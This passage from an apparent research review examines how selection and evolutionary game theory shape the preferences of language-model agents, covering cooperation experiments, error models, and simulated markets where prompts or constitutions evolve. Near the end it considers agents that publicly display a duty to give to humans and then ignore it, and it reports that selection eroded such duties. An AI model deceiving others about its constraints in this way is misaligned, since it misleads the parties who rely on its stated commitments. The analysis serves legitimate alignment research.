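These results imply a limit on how much an agent can gain from a disposition its opponents can see. An agent that plays grim trigger never cooperates again after an opponent defects by mistake, so it loses more to an error-prone opponent than an agent that plays tit-for-tat, which can return to cooperation.

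The kind of machine may matter too. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised profit. Unlike Duffy and colleagues, they did not tell participants their opponent's exact strategy.

### Labels and version numbers

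Before a first encounter, people usually know an opponent only by its label. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of labels with 30 participants, who each played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were in fact GPT-4 Turbo, with the same instructions to maximise its own score.

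Participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7% with the language model. Afterwards, 60% said that the rule-based AI was more reliable than the language model, although both were GPT-4 Turbo. The label may not have caused the whole gap directly, because the model received the participants' choices as input and could respond to an early defection with more defection. The sample was also small, and the difference came mainly from the 15 men. But the experiment shows that people can treat the same agent differently because of its label.

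Other experiments support this. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites work by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew they were playing against GPT. It also describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people and a language model could talk before playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation was high when the prompt told the model to care about fairness, unlike when it told the model to be cooperative or selfish. An opponent who knows the model's name but not its prompt would miss this difference.

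A more specific label, such as a version number, helps an opponent only if that version behaves consistently across prompts and situations. Experience with an earlier version helps even less, since Affonso found that cooperation changed greatly between successive releases. Anwar and Georgalos used one fixed version of GPT-5.2 with one prompt, so what participants learned in the first game still applied in the seventh. Outside the laboratory, a developer can update the model and a user can rewrite the prompt without the opponent knowing.

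Everybody sees a model's name, but this signal carries little information about how the agent will play. When opponents know only the name, Pardo's result on nearly uninformative signals is therefore a better guide than results that assume accurate signals. A record of how the same model played with the same prompt would be much stronger evidence, especially if it included rounds after an opponent had defected.

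## What selection favours when agents make errors

When types are visible and nobody makes mistakes, conditional cooperators spread because they cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents. Language model agents sometimes fail at either task, and the two failures affect selection very differently.

### The earlier example with errors

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and let x be the share of conditional cooperators. Suppose that every player, whatever its type, plays the opposite of what it intends with probability e, which is below one half. Two players who both intend to cooperate then average 3 − e − e² points each, and two who both intend to defect average 1 + 3e − e². The difference is 2 − 4e. Only pairs of conditional cooperators intend to cooperate, so their average advantage over selfish agents is

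x(2 − 4e).

If players err 10% of the time, the advantage is 1.6x instead of 2x. Conditional cooperators spread more slowly, but they still gain at any positive share.

Errors are rarely this even. Let c be the probability that two conditional cooperators reach mutual cooperation, and suppose that they both defect otherwise. Let q be the probability that a conditional cooperator wrongly cooperates with a selfish agent, who always defects. On average,

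- conditional cooperators earn x(1 + 2c) + (1 − x)(1 − q), and
- selfish agents earn 1 + 4qx.

The conditional cooperators' advantage is therefore x(2c − 3q) − q.

| c | q | Conditional cooperators gain if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x is above 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | x is above 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | x is above 1/7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | x is above 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | never |

The kind of error agents make matters more than how often they make it. Conditional cooperators that fail to cooperate with each other 40% of the time can still spread from any starting share, as long as they never cooperate with selfish agents. If they always cooperate with each other but mistakenly cooperate with selfish agents 20% of the time, they die out when they are rare. With each such mistake, the conditional cooperator loses 1 point and the selfish agent gains 4.

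This weakens the secret-handshake argument, which says that visible preferences lead to efficient outcomes because rare mutants can recognise each other. When x is close to zero, the advantage is about −q, so even a small q stops these mutants from spreading. If selfish agents also cooperate by mistake, rare conditional cooperators lose ground only if they make this mistake more often than selfish agents do. Conditional cooperators are safer once established, because when x is close to 1 their advantage is 2c − 4q, which is positive as long as q is less than half of c.

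A c of 0.6 is realistic for language models. Conditional cooperators who recognise each other face a stag hunt, and copies of a model reached the better outcome in 57% of the stag hunts that Cobben and colleagues ran. The value of q varies more. Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver strategy cooperates with a constant defector in every other round, so its q is 0.5 in a long game. GPT-4o's grim trigger does so only once, so its q is close to zero. Both strategies always cooperate with a cooperative partner, but only grim trigger can spread among constant defectors.

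### Noisy choice when preferences are hidden

When agents cannot see each other's preferences and choose without error, selection favours behaviour that maximises material payoff, which is how an agent that cares only about its own payoff behaves. If agents instead choose according to the quantal response model, such an agent makes mistakes, and an agent with different preferences may earn more.

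Suppose that λ is 1 and the partner defects. Defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0, so a selfish agent defects 73% of the time. An agent that gets 2 extra units of utility from defecting values it at 3, so it defects 95% of the time and earns 0.95 points on average instead of 0.73. The extra utility makes defecting more attractive than its points alone would, which partly offsets the noise in the agent's choices.

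In a population of selfish agents with λ at 1, each cooperates 23% of the time by mistake and averages 1.63 points. A rare newcomer with the bonus cooperates 4% of the time and averages 1.86, so its type spreads. Once every agent has the bonus, the average falls to 1.13 points, because agents benefit less often from their partners' mistakes. An agent with an even larger bonus would then score higher than the rest. Selection therefore moves preferences away from material payoff, even though behaviour moves towards universal defection, as it does without errors.

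The bonus helps only in games where defecting is the right choice. Suppose the agent plays the stag hunt with a partner who is certain to hunt stag, and its bonus applies to hunting hare. A selfish agent hunts stag 73% of the time, but the agent with the bonus does so only 27% of the time. An agent that cares three times as much about every point would make the right choice 95% of the time in both games. In the quantal response formula, tripling all utilities has the same effect as tripling λ. Selection across many games therefore favours stronger preferences or more precise choice over a taste for one action.

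### Utility functions that compensate for limits

Preferences cannot keep getting stronger forever if an agent's evaluations have a limited range. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assume that happiness has an upper and a lower bound, and that a person cannot distinguish between options that would make them almost equally happy. Selection then favours a happiness function that is steep where it matters most for the person's choices.

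Suppose an agent's utility runs from 0 to 1 and the agent notices only differences of at least 0.1. If its utility rises evenly over payoffs from 0 to 100, it cannot distinguish options less than 10 points apart. If nearly all its choices involve payoffs between 40 and 60, it would do better with a function that rises from 0 to 1 over just that range, because it could then notice differences of 2 points. It would be indifferent between 70 and 90 points, but would rarely face that choice. Economists call such a function second-best, because it is the best available given the agent's limits. Nick Netzer reached a related result in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (2009).

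The same reasoning applies to instructions for a language model. In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer expected to take in $4,800 when the true average was about $4,560. If this buyer is instructed to insist on an apparent profit of at least $240, it will avoid contracts that lose money. It would look greedy to an observer who didn't know about the calculation error. If a newer model didn't make the error, the same instruction would cause the buyer to turn down profitable deals.

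Second-best preferences may have only a small advantage. In the simulations by Galeazzi and Franke, where agents lacked a belief about their opponent 1% of the time, the regret type earned one or two thousandths of a point more than the payoff type, with average earnings of about 6.6 points. In a small population, chance would easily outweigh such a difference.

### Do optimisers drive out simpler agents?

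Models of preference evolution usually assume that all agents best respond, so they cannot show whether selection would produce such agents. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, says that one of the central questions evolutionary game theory answers is when it is reasonable to assume rationality. The field's answers give only limited support to that assumption.

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) models competition between "dumb" players, who always play the same action, and players at increasing levels of smartness, who know how common the less smart players are and how they play. In a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where reasoning leads to a single action, dumb players who happen to play that action do exactly as well as smart players. If intelligence reduces a player's payoff, and the reduction grows with each level, players above some level die out.

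Simpler agents survive partly because an agent only has to do better than average to increase its share. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors. A winning action earns 2.35, a tie earns 1 and a losing action earns 0. A fourth action earns 1.1 against each of the other three. It is never a best response, because mixing the other three evenly earns about 1.12 against any of them. But when nearly everyone plays rock, the average payoff is close to 1, so the fourth action's share grows. Paper's share grows faster but starts out tiny, and by the time paper is common, scissors has become the best response. The population keeps cycling and the fourth action survives.

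This example depends on selection in separate generations and on each player inheriting a single action. But Dekel and Scotchmer also found that a dominated action can survive against optimisers who best respond to the previous generation's play. Such optimisers resemble an agent that learns from past games and assumes its opponents will not change.

Reasoning further than other players can also be a disadvantage. In the 11–20 game, undercutting the other player by one shekel earns 20 more. In a population of level-1 players, who ask for 19, a level-2 player earns 38, but a level-3 player earns only 17, less than the level-1 players. If the population contains only levels 1 and 2, selection settles at 5% level 1 and 95% level 2, and both earn 19. In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) found more generally that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. In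 an earlier version, Mohlin (2009) concluded that evolution does not generally lead to Nash play in unfamiliar games.

Intelligence is more valuable when the games keep changing. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, found that in that setting the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires gives a clear advantage over less sophisticated rules. Stahl had anticipated this objection and replied that a simple type could inherit a separate action for each game. But with two actions and 20 games, there are over a million possible lists of inherited actions, and none of them covers a new game.

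*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* uses this point to defend the indirect evolutionary approach. If complex strategies are penalised, selection in a single game favours a fixed action. Across many games, maximising one utility function can be less complex than storing a separate rule for each game, so agents with other-regarding preferences can be stable. This argument applies better to general-purpose language model agents, which constantly face new situations, than to agents that perform a single task.

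Best responding can also be a disadvantage if opponents' types are visible. In *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, Banerjee and Weibull (1993) study players who can condition their choice on their opponent's type, and discuss examples in which evolution then leads away from Nash equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that in a game of chicken a driver earns 4 points for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. An optimiser who recognises a driver programmed to go straight will swerve, so the programmed driver earns 4 and the optimiser earns 1. Two optimisers playing the mixed equilibrium average 2 each. Programmed drivers spread until they make up two thirds of the population, when both types average only 1.33 points.

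### Three defences of the assumption

Economists often defend the assumption that agents optimise by saying that agents only need to behave as if they did. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition removes firms that do not come close to maximising profit, whether or not their managers calculate anything. Blume and Easley offer some theoretical support, describing a simple economy in which market selection leads to an equilibrium with correct expectations even though not every agent learns rationally.

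This defence has two weaknesses when applied to preference evolution. Competition removes behaviour that loses money, so it can explain why an agent acts as if it were maximising its material payoff, but not why a conditional cooperator would act as if it were maximising a different utility function, as the models assume. Selection also has little time to correct behaviour in rare situations. When a new type appears, almost no other agent has met it, yet the results on visible preferences depend on opponents responding to it correctly from the start.

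Another defence is that training and experience remove errors. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on payoff made the buyer a much better bargainer against a fixed kind of seller. But errors are harder to remove when all players are learning, because each player's improvement changes the problem for the others.

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, examines this with the quantal response model. He starts with players who choose at random and gradually raises their precision, the equivalent of λ, for as long as play settles down. In some games, play stops settling down at a certain precision, which he treats as a barrier to further learning.

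Matching pennies is a simple example of such instability. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and each player repeatedly responds to the other's latest frequency of choosing heads. If one player's frequency is 1 percentage point from one half, the other's response is about λ percentage points from one half. Deviations therefore shrink and play settles at the equilibrium when λ is below 1, but they grow and play keeps cycling when λ is above 1. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment makes play more stable, so the barrier depends on how agents learn.

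Learners can also get stuck at a poor outcome without making any errors. In simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma by McAvoy and colleagues, two selfish learners that started from mutual defection never escaped it, because neither could gain by changing its strategy slightly.

The third defence is that newer models make fewer mistakes. This is true of simple choices, such as those in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, where only the older models made mistakes. Fewer errors bring the earlier example closer to the standard result. With c at 1 and q at 0.02, conditional cooperators need only about a 1% share to start spreading.

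Progress is less clear where agents have to randomise or coordinate. The recent models Foster tested almost never randomised without a tool. In Cobben and colleagues' stag hunts, copies of GPT-5.2 reached the better outcome less often than copies of GPT-4o did. Coordination depends on both players' expectations, so improving each player's reasoning does not necessarily raise c.

### Preferences that come with skills and prompts

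Users who choose an agent get its preferences and skills together. Suppose two models each have half of a market. Model A gives a weight of 0.5 to other people's earnings and earns 12 points because it plans well. Model B is selfish and earns 10 because it plans badly. If their market shares grow in proportion to earnings, model A's share rises to about 55%, and the average weight on other people's earnings rises from 0.25 to 0.27. This can happen even if model A would earn one point more if it were selfish.

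In the long run, the result depends on whether users can separate altruism from planning ability. If a prompt can make model A selfish without making it plan worse, that version earns 13 points and displaces both others. If altruism is built into the model's weights, or if removing it also harms useful abilities, altruism may persist because of the skills that come with it. Prompts are much easier to copy and combine than weights, so selection can probably separate traits faster when they depend on the prompt.

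The benefit of a preference can also depend on which model acts on it, as it did for the aggressive attitudes in the tournaments by Willis and colleagues. Selection could therefore favour different attitudes among users of different models.

### A simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when selection acts on prompts. Each market had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions that come before each task). In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer.

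One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another did not penalise mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt to create a replacement. The agents had no memory, and neither they nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rules. A neutral version had no payments and replaced two random agents each round. The table shows averages from ten runs of each version.

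| | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine for errors** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Charge for tokens** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, prompts evolved into instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token count had a correlation of 0.82. In 8 of the 10 runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

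In the neutral version, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that up to half of the 57-point rise in the first market may have come from rewriting rather than selection. In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to counteract Claude's tendency to elaborate.

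The markets had not settled after 25 rounds. An agent that pays for tokens profits only if it uses fewer than 100 per answer, and the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. Longer runs might therefore have produced even shorter answers.

Selection in the second market favoured prompts that stopped the underlying model from writing out its working. The model itself never changed, but someone who saw only the survivors might conclude that the market had favoured agents that didn't care about being right. The experiment does not test best responses to opponents, because the agents never interacted.

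Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents did interact, playing a game of repeated donations over ten generations. The top half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after the survivors advised them. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral version, so these differences may come from how each model writes new strategies rather than from selection.

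### Evolving constitutions

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates 100 farms, each an agent whose preferences are written as a constitution of up to ten principles. Fifty farms grow barley and fifty grow hops, and each needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. A farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. The model gpt-6-luna makes all the decisions. In each of 100 rounds, the software replaces 40 farms, and farms that invest more are more likely to pass on their constitution to the new ones. Giving beer to humans therefore reduces a farm's chance of passing on its constitution.

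All farms started with the same constitution, and Chassang compared four:

- Altruists give humans at least half of their beer.
- Enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that do not commit to giving at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that do not restrict their own trade in the same way.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers give less to humans when their partner does not commit to giving, and relax their trade restrictions when average giving falls below 40%.

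The theory behind these constitutions assumes that farms can see each other's type. Altruists are vulnerable to selfish mutants, which trade just as often and expand faster. Enforcers exclude selfish farms, but nobody punishes a farm for dropping the trade rule, so altruists can gradually replace enforcers, and selfish farms can then return. Norm enforcers also exclude farms that drop the rule, so they can resist any rare mutant.

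Norm enforcers are still vulnerable when their share of the population falls below a threshold, much as in the prisoner's dilemma with errors. Let u be the share of selfish farms and s the share of beer that norm enforcers give away. Each type trades only with its own kind, so norm enforcers expand at a rate of (1 − s)(1 − u) and selfish farms at a rate of u. If s is one half, the norm enforcers' share grows only when it is above two thirds. A run of chance mutations can push it below that level, and the reverse change is much less likely. With ten farms and rare mutations that are equally likely in both directions, the formula implies that norm enforcers would dominate only about 0.2% of the time.

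In theory, pragmatic norm enforcers solve this problem by acting like selfish farms when there are too few of them. Hidden conditional cooperators survive in the earlier example for the same reason. In Chassang's two-type model, pragmatic norm enforcers dominate at least half the time if mutations are rare and the thresholds for changing behaviour are high enough. The table shows totals from the simulations, averaged over ten runs.

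| | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| **Enforcers** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| **Norm enforcers** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic norm enforcers** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The ranking by share of beer fits the theory, but giving declined under all four constitutions. With the first three, it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds. Norm enforcers also gave humans hardly any more beer than ordinary enforcers did, because they turned down so many trades. The pragmatic version did better, but some of its advantage may come from its farms also learning the population's average level of giving, which was not part of the other constitutions.

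Rewriting, as well as selection, could have caused the decline. In each round, each farm had a 25% chance of having one of its ten possible principles rewritten from scratch by the model. A particular principle therefore had a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, and an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds along a line of descent. The new text could restore the duty to give beer to humans, but Chassang notes that there are many more ways to weaken such a principle than to rediscover it. All four treatments combined rewriting with selection, so a neutral version like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment would help to separate the two effects.

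The protection enforcers get from refusing to trade also depends on seeing a partner's real constitution. Current standards for identifying agents reveal much less. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, which requires an agent to publish a card listing details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but does not certify limits on its behaviour. If a farm could display a duty to give beer to humans and then ignore it, enforcers would trade with it, and the farm would expand faster than they did.
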